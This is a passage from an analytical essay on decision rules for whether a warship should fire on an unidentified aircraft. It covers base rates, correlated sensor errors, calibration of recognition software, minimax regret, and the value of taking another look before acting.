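The figure of 0.88 assumes that the sensors err independently, so the second repeats only 5 per cent of the first sensor's false flags, about 25 out of 490. If it repeats half of them, the probability after two flags is about 0.42. If it flags exactly the same tracks as the first, the probability stays at 0.28. The ship is no longer justified in firing once the second sensor repeats more than about 12 per cent of the false flags.

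Different hardware or software does not guarantee that two systems will err independently. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested two neural networks that recognise vehicles in radar images. One had learned from ordinary photographs and the other from about 180,000 radar images before Shaya trained both on the task. He then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained the networks again on the strip of ground that remained. They still named the right military vehicle 73 and 79 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 10 per cent. Both networks can therefore identify vehicles in that collection from the surroundings alone.

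On a larger collection of civilian vehicles, the first network scored 97 per cent on the kinds of scene it had trained on but 23 per cent on new ones, where the second scored 17 per cent. Both did better on new scenes when Shaya hid the background, so the background had been causing some of their errors. These are ground vehicles rather than aircraft, and the results don't show how often both networks make the same error. But an officer who treated the two networks' agreement as two independent pieces of evidence would be overconfident.

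People can also make the same error because they rely on the same evidence. The belief aboard Vincennes that the airliner was an F-14 came from one momentary signal, and operators who repeated the identification added no new evidence for it.

### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a signal is present in noisy evidence. *Beyond detection rate* includes a primer on the theory's simplest form, in which each case has a score, the strength of its evidence. Hostile aircraft tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the bell curves of the two groups' scores overlap. The observer sets a criterion and responds "hostile" to every score above it. Wherever the observer sets it, some harmless aircraft will score above it or some hostile ones below it, and usually both.

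The theory separates bias, which is where the observer puts the criterion, from sensitivity (d′), which is how far apart the two curves are. A plain error rate combines the two. When the curves have equal width, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of hostile aircraft that the observer flags, F is the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into a distance on the standard bell curve. The warship's sensor has a d′ of about 3.3. If its operators make the criterion stricter, they flag fewer harmless aircraft but miss more hostile ones, and d′ stays the same. The table applies this to the same 10,000 tracks, assuming the ship attacks whatever its rule selects.

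| Rule | Mistaken attacks | Missed threats | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| One sensor that flags 5% of harmless tracks | 490 | 10 | 148,000 |
| Same sensor, set to flag 1% | 98 | 34 | 32,800 |
| Same sensor, set to flag 0.1% | 10 | 84 | 11,400 |
| Two independent sensors at 5%, both must flag | 25 | 20 | 9,300 |

Attacking every flagged aircraft at the original setting is far worse than never attacking, even though the sensor correctly identifies 95 per cent of each kind of aircraft. A stricter setting lowers the total a great deal, but no setting of the single sensor brings it much below 11,300. Adding the second sensor does better because it supplies new evidence. With mistaken attacks held to 25, the single sensor would miss about 63 threats, compared with 20 when both sensors are used.

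*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that the rewards and penalties for each kind of error shift a human observer's criterion, which is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting that something is there. The guidance American commanders issued after the attack on the Stark could make captains quicker to fire without making it easier to tell an airliner from a fighter.

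Psychologists use the same measures to score people who must decide quickly whether to shoot armed and unarmed figures on a screen. Someone's readiness to shoot is in theory separate from their ability to spot a gun, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. They were strongly related among the participants in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, and the analysis had to control for one when examining the other.

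### Capping one error instead

Some people will consider the rule in the last row of the table unacceptable because of its 25 mistaken attacks, whatever the total. They could use an approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1920s and 1930s, in which the user sets a maximum rate for the more serious error and then chooses the rule that makes the other error as rare as possible. For the warship, a navy might decide that its software may flag no more than one harmless track in 1,000. With one sensor, the best rule under that cap misses 42 per cent of hostile aircraft.

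A cap is attractive because the navy can set it without knowing the base rate or deciding how bad each error is. But the cap still implies a relative weight for the two errors. With one track in 50 hostile, a cap of one in 1,000 leads to the same decisions as treating a mistaken attack as about 2.4 times as bad as a missed threat. If the fighting intensifies and one track in five is hostile, the same cap implies that a mistaken attack is about 29 times as bad. The navy may have good reasons to keep its cap in wartime, but it should know that the relative weight it implicitly gives a mistaken attack has risen by a factor of twelve.

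It is also easy to cap the wrong rate. The Neyman-Pearson cap applies to the share of harmless aircraft that the ship attacks, not to the share of its attacks that are on harmless aircraft. At the sensor's original setting, the first share is 5 per cent and the second is 72 per cent. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) stresses that controlling one rate does not control the other.

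Rava and Gang also show that the uncapped error can be large. On American data about which defendants reoffend, a standard Neyman-Pearson classifier kept one error near or below its cap of 25 per cent, while the other was well above that figure. If the two groups overlap enough, no classifier can keep both errors within strict limits while deciding every case, even when the groups' exact distributions are known. Rava and Gang therefore leave doubtful cases undecided, which for a weapon would mean deferral, and their method limits both errors among the cases it does decide. The guarantee still holds if the proportion of hostile cases changes, but it requires hostile and harmless cases each to look as they did in the data, a condition that an enemy pilot can deliberately break by flying like an airliner.

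*The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026), a history of statistical testing, notes that the Neyman-Pearson framework has been used in practice mainly in fields with plenty of prior information, such as industrial quality control. A factory can inspect thousands of parts a day, but a navy has very few genuine attacks to learn from, so its estimate of how often it misses threats will be much less reliable than its estimate of how often it raises false alarms.

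### When 0.99 does not mean 99 per cent

The attack threshold is useful only if the crew can compare it with a real probability. Recognition software usually supplies a confidence score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten aircraft that score 0.9 turn out to be hostile. Many neural networks produce their scores with a function called softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs so that, like probabilities, they are positive and add up to one. This rescaling doesn't ensure that the scores match how often the network is right.

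The gap between a score and the actual probability can be large. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals in small photographs and compared its scores on 10,000 new images with the correct answers. The scores were much too extreme, and on the fitted correction curve a raw score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.66. If the warship's software were miscalibrated to the same degree, the crew should hold its fire at 0.99, because the probability would reach 0.75 only at a score above roughly 0.999.

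Engineers can recalibrate a network by fitting such a curve to examples with known answers, but the results depend on the method. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compared standard methods on radar images of military vehicles. Two helped little or made the scores worse. The most reliable was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. With only a tenth of the training data, changing a single setting in one of the poorer methods cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6.

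A network that is calibrated in one place can also be badly wrong in another. Suppose a score of 0.95 is accurate on a test set in which half the aircraft are hostile. In waters where one aircraft in 50 is hostile, the same evidence implies a probability of only 0.28 that the aircraft is hostile. A crew that knows both base rates can easily correct this error. Errors caused by new surroundings or new types of aircraft are harder to correct, because standard recalibration needs labelled examples from the place where the system will operate. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that such examples are often missing.

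There is also no general fix for poor calibration on unfamiliar data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks that included chest X-rays, mammograms and ordinary photographs. Measures that improved calibration on unfamiliar data often made it worse on familiar data. None of the tasks was military, but a navy would face a similar trade-off, because its familiar data would come from peacetime and a measure that improved calibration in war could worsen it in peacetime.

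Objects that the software has never seen are a particular problem. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network had reference images of most vehicles at the test angle, but not of a few. It recognised those few only 9 per cent of the time and usually labelled them as vehicles it had images of. When no vehicle had reference images at that angle, it recognised 22 per cent of the same group, so adding images of some vehicles had made it worse at recognising the rest. A partial remedy is to measure how far an image lies from anything in the training data. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) describes such distances as more reliable than softmax scores, which tend to be overconfident.

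Franck and colleagues propose monitoring a network while it is in use, with a running tally that sounds an alarm when the network's predictions stop matching outcomes. In their simulations, the alarm took about 37 cases on average to detect that the true odds had doubled. But about half of the simulated cases were events, and the operator learned the outcome every time. A ship might take years to encounter enough hostile aircraft for the same check.

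### Who decides what the errors cost?

Neyman and Pearson thought that mathematics could show how to control the two errors, but that the user should decide how to balance them. Under the division of labour that DeWees and colleagues propose, the warship's software would supply p, and a commander would supply A and M.

DeWees and colleagues have a good argument against relying on people to estimate probabilities. People tend to judge probability by how easily examples come to mind and to neglect base rates, and most cannot combine even two conditional probabilities correctly. The argument for having commanders decide how much a target is worth in lives is moral. DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that this decision puts a value on life, and they want an identifiable person to answer for it. Commanders would refine their numbers by choosing between realistic hypothetical cases, and would record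 the result. In one example, a commander tells a pilot that she has a 12 per cent chance of dying and that the target is worth the risk.

The division works only if the software reports a probability. A system that only labels an aircraft "hostile" contains a criterion, and whoever set it has made part of the commander's choice. Patriot's broad classification rules in 2003 were such a choice, and they implied a judgement about the value of a friendly pilot's life, whether or not anyone saw them that way. In keeping with the proposal, Elkan advises programmers to train the classifier on the data as it stands and then bring in the costs as a separate, explicit step.

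Commanders may find it more natural to set a certainty threshold than to state how much worse a mistaken attack is than a missed threat. In *Uncertainty Quantification*, Reed, a US Air Force major, proposes that they set minimum levels of certainty in advance for each category of action. Her worked example is a catalogue of objects in space. Above 95 per cent certainty, the software updates the catalogue by itself. Between 75 and 95 per cent, it looks for a match in signals intelligence or passes the case to a human. If those figures were attack thresholds, 95 per cent would imply that a mistaken attack is 19 times as bad as a missed threat, and 75 per cent that it is three times as bad. Since any attack threshold implies such a ratio, it would be sensible to show the ratio to the commander who sets the threshold.

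Without such care, the numbers may come from whoever builds the system. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, want automated network defences to follow their users' preferences. For a small demonstration, they had to supply the values themselves, such as a loss of 800 points if an attacker reaches a target computer and 50 for resetting every machine. They say they chose these "somewhat arbitrarily". That is harmless in a demonstration, but placeholder values tend to remain in finished products.

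One objection is that lives cannot be measured on a common scale. A equals 300 in the warship example because every death counts equally, which is a contestable judgement. Unlike the passengers, the sailors accepted a risk of attack when they enlisted, but their captain also has special duties to them. Decision theory does not determine how many sailors' lives should count for as much as one passenger's.

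There is a common but only partly convincing argument for stating how much worse one error is than the other, which is that every decision implies a ratio anyway. A captain who fires when the probability of a threat is 0.8 and holds fire when it is 0.7 is acting as if a mistaken attack were between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a missed threat, even if the comparison appals him. But he may act on a different ratio next week, in which case his choices don't reveal a stable one, and someone who believes that certain acts are simply forbidden isn't weighing the two errors against each other at all.

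An officer rarely needs to know exactly how bad a mistaken attack is compared with a missed threat. After two independent flags, attacking has the lower expected regret as long as a mistaken attack is less than about 7.4 times as bad as a missed threat. After one flag, attacking has the lower expected regret only if a mistaken attack is less than 0.39 times as bad. Two officers who put the ratio at 1 and at 7 disagree profoundly about the value of the passengers' lives, but both should attack after two flags and hold fire after one. Their disagreement matters only when the strength of the evidence falls between those two cases. An officer who put the ratio at 20 would hold fire even after two flags, and we couldn't show by arithmetic that his ratio is wrong.

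The other objection is that values set in advance cover only the situations that someone foresaw. An aircraft might be carrying a defector, or be a damaged bomber whose pilot is trying to surrender. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only if the whole system stays responsive to human reasons, and they want to preserve people's capacity to show mercy. A table of values can include a bonus for sparing a crippled enemy, but someone has to think of it beforehand, and the software has to recognise the case.

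DeWees and colleagues reply that commanders should be able to adjust the values to the situation. That would meet much of the objection in an operation planned over several days, such as the strikes on Iran in February 2026. It would help less on a ship with three minutes left, because the captain would have to notice what was unusual about the aircraft, work out how it should change A or M, and enter the new number. If he has time to do this, he can probably decide for himself whether to fire. But captains in a hurry miss context too. Aboard Vincennes, a suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial was neglected.

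Values fixed in advance are therefore easiest to defend when cases are very similar and mercy is hardly a consideration, as when a missile is already flying at the ship. They are much harder to defend for an aircraft with people aboard. The law of war also sets its own standard of certainty, which a captain cannot avoid by choosing a low value for A.

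## What if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Even after deciding how bad each error is, a commander needs a probability to compare with the attack threshold. In war that probability may be little better than a guess. Enemies learn which behaviour draws fire and avoid it. Field conditions differ from test conditions, and software can fail in new surroundings, as Shaya's networks did. Real attacks are also rare, so there are few past cases to count.

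Scarce data alone can make the probabilities unreliable. Suppose the base rate of one in 50 comes from 100 tracks that the navy later identified, two of which were hostile. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. After two independent flags, the probability that the aircraft is hostile could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.96, which includes the attack threshold of 0.75. Uncertainty about the sensors' error rates would widen that range.

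Economists use "ambiguity" for cases like this, where a decision-maker can list the possible states but has no credible probabilities for them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews the decision rules that can still be used and cautions that they can show a choice to be reasonable but not optimal.

### Minimax loss and minimax regret

The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is minimax loss, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. It picks the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Leonard Savage proposed a variant in 1951, minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

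As a third option, the warship's crew may be able to warn the aircraft by radio and manoeuvre away. Suppose the loss from doing this is 40 if the aircraft is hostile, because the ship gives up its best shot, and 10 if it is not, because the ship leaves its station.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Hold fire | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Warn and manoeuvre | 40 | 10 | 40 |

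Warning wins under both rules. In each state some action costs nothing, so losses and regrets are the same numbers.

The two rules give different answers when one state is bad whatever the crew does. Suppose the aircraft, if hostile, is part of a raid that will kill 300 people on other ships regardless. Every loss in the "hostile" column rises by 300, so the worst losses become 300 for attacking, 400 for holding fire and 340 for warning. Under minimax loss, the crew should now attack, because of deaths that it cannot prevent. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this focus on the worst state as a central objection to the rule. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic". Under minimax regret, the 300 cancels out, and the crew should still warn.

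Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax loss and 0.329 under minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325, only 0.004 less than minimax regret. But equally likely scenarios favour a rule that ignores likelihood, and the warship's two states are far from equally likely.

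Minimax loss makes more sense when an opponent chooses the state to do the most harm. Early theorists treated decisions under uncertainty this way, as the title of Milnor's (1951) axiomatic comparison, *Games Against Nature*, suggests. An enemy commander does choose whether to send a bomber. But nobody sends an airliner in order to harm the warship, and firing on an airliner is the worse of the warship's two possible mistakes.

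### Does the rule ignore good evidence?

If the crew applies minimax regret separately to each aircraft, it will always choose to warn and manoeuvre. Whether there is one flag or three makes no difference, because both states remain possible and the regrets are unchanged.

With expected regret, by contrast, the best action changes as evidence builds up. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, attacking has an expected regret of 300(1 − p), holding fire 100p, and warning 10 + 30p. The crew should hold fire when p is below about 0.14, attack when it is above about 0.88, and warn in between. Adding the option to warn raises the attack threshold from 0.75 to about 0.88, and the probability after two independent flags is only just above that.

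Warning every aircraft leads to a high total loss when most are harmless. Over the 10,000 tracks in the earlier example, the loss is 200 × 40 + 9,800 × 10 = 106,000, compared with 20,000 for never attacking.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that the navy should apply it to rules chosen before any aircraft appears. In Wald's theory, a plan assigns an action to every possible piece of evidence and is judged by its average performance in each state. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, favours this approach and points to clinical trials. In a balanced trial, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, whereas minimax loss ignores the trial data.

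The reply works well for a ship with two independent sensors, where it gives a plan that uses the evidence and needs no base rate. Among plans that do not randomise, the best under minimax regret is to attack if both sensors flag the aircraft, warn if only one does and hold fire if neither does. Its expected regret is about 4 if the aircraft is hostile and 2 if it is not, compared with a worst case of 40 for always warning.

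With one sensor, the best plan is now to attack every flagged aircraft and hold fire otherwise, with an expected regret of 5 if the aircraft is hostile and 15 if it is harmless. This policy was far worse than never attacking when one track in 50 was hostile. With warning available, it could be the best policy only if more than about 28 per cent of tracks were hostile. By following this plan to avoid stating a base rate, the navy would unintentionally act as if the rate were that extreme.

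In the single-sensor case, the plan can also conflict with the later choice. A captain who applies minimax regret in port will plan to fire after a flag, but if he applies it again once the flag appears, he will warn instead. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out axioms for a version of the rule in which the plan and the later choice agree.

### Can an option that nobody chooses change the decision?

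The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option can reverse the choice between two others, even if nobody picks the new one. The following example has three options, labelled A, B and C (this A is not the A in the threshold formula).

| | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
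| A | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 20 | 0 | n/a | 20 |

Without C, the best possible losses are 0 in the first state and 5 in the second. B's largest regret is then 11 − 5 = 6, and B is chosen. Adding C lowers the best possible loss in the second state to 0, which raises B's largest regret to 11, and A is chosen instead.

People can rig a minimax-regret decision by adding an option. Anderson and Zachary prove that a suitable addition can turn any option that is strictly the best in some scenario into the minimax-regret choice. They discuss firms bidding for public projects, but a staff officer who disliked plan B could do the same by adding a plan C to the briefing. They also show that pairwise choices can be circular, with y preferred to x, z to y, and x to z.

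An added option has this effect only if it is strictly best in at least one state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore unaffected by ordinary decoys, which are options worse than one already on the list. C is not an ordinary decoy, because it would have let the commander avoid all loss in the second state.

Manski makes a more basic argument that a decision-maker faces one actual list of options and has no reason to care whether his choice would be consistent with choices from other lists. He should worry instead about choosing an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse, and minimax regret never selects such an action when it yields a single answer. Manski also notes that Chernoff gave no argument for his condition beyond finding it reasonable.

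This reply is persuasive for a one-off choice, but less so for a navy writing rules for many ships, because different ships have different lists of options. A ship with damaged steering can't manoeuvre, and it would be odd if losing that option changed how its captain ranked two unrelated ones. The reply also doesn't help when the person who writes the list wants a particular result.

But Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, a decision rule that depends only on regrets and can't be upset by added options must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. To be fully consistent in this way, a commander who turned to minimax regret because he had no probabilities he trusted would have to choose as if he had some. Savage himself favoured probability. In the preface to a later edition of his book on the foundations of statistics, Savage (1972) described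 personal probability, a person's own degree of belief, as the best key yet known to valid applications of probability.

### Who writes the list of scenarios?

Minimax rules are also very sensitive to which states are listed. Suppose a staff officer adds a state in which the aircraft carries a missile that would sink the ship and kill 350 sailors unless the crew shot first. The largest regret is then 350 for both holding fire and warning, but still 300 for attacking, so the crew should attack under minimax regret. The result is the same whether the chance of such a missile is one in ten or one in a million.

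Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Removing far-fetched scenarios would help, but deciding which ones are far-fetched requires judging their probability. The list of scenarios can also be too short. Manski observes that decision theory assumes the decision-maker has listed every state that could occur, so it offers no protection against kinds of attack nobody has imagined.

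The rule has a further weakness when engineers use it to train software. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies a method in which one program keeps choosing the training cases where another program, the learner, has the most regret. In the paper's main example, some mazes look identical but have their goals in different places. The learner can only guess, so its regret on these mazes stays high and the first program keeps choosing them. The learner no longer gets the ordinary mazes it could still master, and it stops improving. A weapon trained in this way might keep seeing bombers that look exactly like airliners and never learn to recognise the ones that don't. The paper's remedy is to keep the guarantee for the worst cases, then minimise the largest regret among the rest, and repeat. When much of the regret was unavoidable,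 this significantly outperformed the standard method in the paper's experiments.

### Using a range of probabilities

A commander who distrusts the figure of 0.88 may still be able to give a range for the probability. He can then find each action's highest expected regret within that range and choose the action for which it is lowest. This is the same as minimizing expected regret when the range is a single number, and the same as minimax regret when the range runs from 0 to 1.

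After two flags, the probability range from the 100 identified tracks is 0.47 to 0.96. Attacking has its highest expected regret, about 160, at the bottom of the range. Holding fire and warning have their highest at the top, about 96 and 39 respectively. Warning has the lowest of these three maximums, so the ship should warn, although the single estimate of 0.88 narrowly favoured attacking. In general, the ship should hold fire if the whole range is below about 0.14, attack if the whole range is above roughly 0.88, and warn otherwise.

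Using a range of probabilities does not solve the problem of added options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player believes that the probability of an opponent's move is at least 0.25. She is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. The problem disappears if she minimises the highest expected loss instead of the highest expected regret. But the warship's decision would then depend again on harm the crew can't prevent. If a raid will kill 300 people elsewhere, the highest expected losses after two flags are 300 for attacking and about 328 for warning, so under this rule the ship should fire.

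The ends of a range also count as much as the middle, even when they are implausible. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives each probability a weight that reflects how seriously the decision-maker takes it, and multiplies the expected regret by that weight. Suppose the captain gives full weight to 0.88 and considers only two other probabilities, the ends of the range. He should attack after two flags only if he gives the ends a weight below about 0.23. That number is hard to defend, and nobody will have time to debate it with three minutes left.

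### Limiting the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Banks use it, often calling it expected shortfall, to measure how badly an investment could turn out. To calculate it at 5 per cent, an analyst ranks an action's possible outcomes from worst to best, takes the worst ones until their probabilities add up to 5 per cent, and averages their losses.

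After two flags, an attack has a 12 per cent chance of hitting a harmless aircraft, so the worst 5 per cent of cases are all mistaken attacks, with an average loss of 300. For warning, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 40. By this measure, attacking is the best option only when the probability of hostility is above about 0.993, and holding fire is best only when it is below about 0.007. A ship that could not manoeuvre would need a probability of about 0.983 before it fired, up from 0.75.

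A navy could also use the measure as a cap, forbidding any attack whose average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases is above, say, 50. The crew could then fire only if the probability was above about 0.992.

The table compares the rules, with the navy applying each one to the aircraft in front of it. All flags come from independent sensors.

| Flags | Probability hostile (range) | Expected regret | Minimax regret | Probability range | Worst 5 per cent |
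|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.02 (0.002 to 0.07) | Hold fire | Warn | Hold fire | Warn |
| One | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.59) | Warn | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Two | 0.88 (0.47 to 0.96) | Attack, narrowly | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Three | 0.993 (0.94 to 0.998) | Attack | Warn | Attack | Warn, narrowly |

Conditional value at risk still needs probabilities, and it depends most on the small ones, which are the hardest to estimate. It suits a commander who trusts his probabilities but won't accept a rare disaster in exchange for a better average. If the probabilities are in doubt, a range of probabilities works better, because it changes the decision only when the doubt is large enough to matter. A range also lets the ship defend itself once the evidence is overwhelming, which minimax regret applied case by case never does.

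### How anticipated regret moves people

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and, separately, David Bell published in 1982, describes how people choose when they expect to feel bad about choosing wrongly. It does not claim that they should choose this way. Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions and, unlike regret theory, does not use probabilities.

In regret theory, a person compares the outcomes of two options in each possible situation and gives large differences disproportionate weight. Suppose an officer can only attack or hold fire, and his discomfort grows with the square of the regret. If a mistaken attack is three times as bad as a missed threat, it feels nine times as bad, so he attacks only when the probability of hostility is at least 0.9, instead of 0.75. Anderson and Zachary note that researchers dispute how well the evidence supports regret theory, and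 that many now prefer prospect theory, a rival account of how people choose under uncertainty.

Engineers have used both kinds of regret in robots. In *Let's Collaborate* (2022), a robot has to build an arch either near a person, who may help or interfere, or out of the person's reach. Building nearby uses 1 unit of energy if the person helps and 7 if the person interferes, while building out of reach uses 5 either way. The robot applies minimax regret, without modeling anyone's feelings, and builds nearby because the largest regret there is 2 units, compared with 4 for building out of reach.

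*Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) built the psychological kind of regret into a simulated team of ten robots searching 1,000 cells for 100 objects. At each cell, a robot could accept its own sensor reading or join a queue for a human operator, who never made a mistake. A wrong reading carried a penalty of 30 points, and the penalty for human help was larger the further back in the queue the robot was. One version of the team minimised the expected penalty, while the other used regret theory, with settings taken from a single participant in the pair's earlier study, *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory* (2018).

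| | Regret theory | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors 70 per cent accurate, help cheap** | | |
| Objects found | 100% | 66% |
| Requests the human handled | 970 | 349 |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 |
| **Sensors 50 per cent accurate, help expensive** | | |
| Objects found | 15% | 19% |
| Requests the human handled | 44 | 134 |
| Duration in steps | 58 | 72 |

The perfect score in the first condition is less impressive because the regret-based team consulted an infallible human 970 times in a search of 1,000 cells. With that much help it could hardly fail to find the objects, and the search took more than twice as long. Jiang and Wang did not test whether raising the penalty for a wrong reading in the other version would have had the same effect. They consider the regret-based decisions more acceptable to operators, but no operators took part in the simulation.

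The second condition matters more for weapons. In it, the sensors were no better than a coin toss, and high costs represented a tired operator. The regret-based robots asked for help about a third as often as the others and found fewer objects. Jiang and Wang consider this sensible because the operator's extra effort would have gained little. That may be acceptable in a search for objects, but an armed robot that behaved the same way would rely most on its own judgement when its sensors were useless.

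## When is it worth waiting, looking again or asking a human?

In most of the calculations so far, the crew chooses once, on the evidence it already has. But a crew that holds fire can usually still attack later, so holding fire is worth more than its expected regret suggests, as long as the crew learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

### What an open option is worth

The chance to learn more before making an irreversible commitment has a value of its own. Economists first showed this for land development, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying such a commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment cannot be reversed, and delay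 brings new information.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out the reasoning in two periods. Suppose that developing a valley brings in 10 in the first year, and in the second year either brings in 100 or loses 80, with equal probability. Developing now is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 on average. Waiting a year without learning anything is worth only 10, the average return from developing in the second year. If the planner will know the outcome by the second year, waiting is worth 50, more than developing now, because she can develop only in the good case. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting when information will arrive minus its value when none will, here 50 − 10 = 40.

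This value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what she learns. But it doesn't always justify delay. If the first year brought in more than 40, she should develop at once, even though the decision is irreversible.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, and firing a missile is close to one. Economists disagree about choices of degree, such as how much to invest. Several found conditions under which the prospect of learning favours caution, and concluded that it often doesn't favour caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the cases where it really doesn't are probably unimportant in practice.

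The argument for waiting weakens if the only way to learn is to act. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of oil off California, a company has a reason to drill some exploratory wells early because drilling can show what is there. Shooting an aircraft down may also reveal what it was, but too late to help. A radio challenge or a change of course is a warship's closest equivalent to an exploratory well, because the aircraft's response may show more than the radar does.

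The effects of delay can also be irreversible. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur describe a society that can't recover what it spends on pollution controls, which is a reason to wait, and can't undo some of the damage from pollution, which is a reason to act early. A warship faces the same conflict once an aircraft is close enough to attack. Stark's crew sent its challenge so late that waiting had lost most of its value.

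### A second look at the aircraft

After one flag, the approaching aircraft is about 28 per cent likely to be hostile, and holding fire has an expected regret of about 27.9. Suppose the crew can instead take a reading from a second, independent sensor and attack only if it also flags the aircraft. The probability that the aircraft is harmless but the second sensor flags it is 0.72 × 0.05, or about 0.036, which contributes 10.8 to the expected regret. The probability that it is hostile but the second sensor misses it is 0.28 × 0.05, or about 0.014, which contributes 1.4. The total is about 12.2, which is about 15.7 lower than the expected regret of holding fire now, so the second reading is worth taking if doing so adds less than that to the expected regret.

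The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of evidence, assuming that the crew takes exactly one more independent reading and then decides.

| Flags so far | Best action now | Expected regret now | Expected regret after one more look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no reading yet | Hold fire | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One | Hold fire | 27.9 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Two | Attack | 35.9 | 6.2 | 29.7 |
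| Three | Attack | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |

Looking again has value only if one of the possible results would change what the crew does. Before any readings, a single look has no value by itself, because the crew would hold fire even after a flag. After three flags, a fourth look by itself has no value either, because the crew would attack even if the reading were clear. Another look is worth most after two flags, when the simple threshold rule already favours attacking. If the crew has time for a third reading, firing at that point is a poor decision, even though it follows the threshold rule correctly.

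The main risk of looking again is that a hostile aircraft may strike first. After one flag, the second look is worth taking unless a hostile aircraft would have more than about a 59 per cent chance of striking in the meantime. That limit is high because the alternative is to hold fire, which exposes the ship to the same strike. After two flags, the limit drops to about 35 per cent because the alternative is to attack, which would prevent the strike.

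A second look is less valuable when the ship has a low-regret alternative. If the ship can also warn the aircraft and manoeuvre away, on the terms in the previous section, it can reduce its expected regret after one flag to 18.4 without new evidence. The second look is then worth only about 6.2. Faults shared by the two sensors also reduce its value. If the second sensor repeats so many of the first one's false flags that the crew should hold fire whatever it reports, there is no point in consulting it.

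### How long to keep looking

The crew can decide after each reading whether to look again, instead of fixing the number of looks in advance. Abraham Wald developed a test for this during the Second World War, so that inspectors could stop sampling a batch of goods as soon as the answer was clear enough. On the warship, the crew starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new reading. A flag from the ship's sensor multiplies it by 19, and a clear reading divides it by 19. The crew attacks if the ratio reaches an upper limit, stands down if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise looks again.

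If α is the share of harmless aircraft that the navy is prepared to attack and β the share of hostile ones it is prepared to miss, Wald's approximate limits are

upper = (1 − β)/α, lower = β/(1 − α).

With α at one in 1,000 and β at one in ten, the limits are about 900 and 0.1. For this sensor, the crew would attack once it had three more flags than clear readings, and stand down once it had one more clear reading than flags. This rule would miss about 5 per cent of hostile aircraft, whereas the best rule for a single reading misses 42 per cent under the same cap on mistaken attacks. The crew would need an average of 1.1 readings for a harmless aircraft and 3.1 for a hostile one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average.

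The navy can also derive the limits from the regret of each error, the base rate and the regret each look adds. Suppose each look adds 2 and the crew already has one flag. The crew should keep looking until clear readings equal flags, then hold fire, or until flags outnumber clear readings by three, then attack. It takes 1.4 more readings on average, and the total expected regret is about 4.8. If the crew had to decide after exactly one more look, the total would be 14.2.

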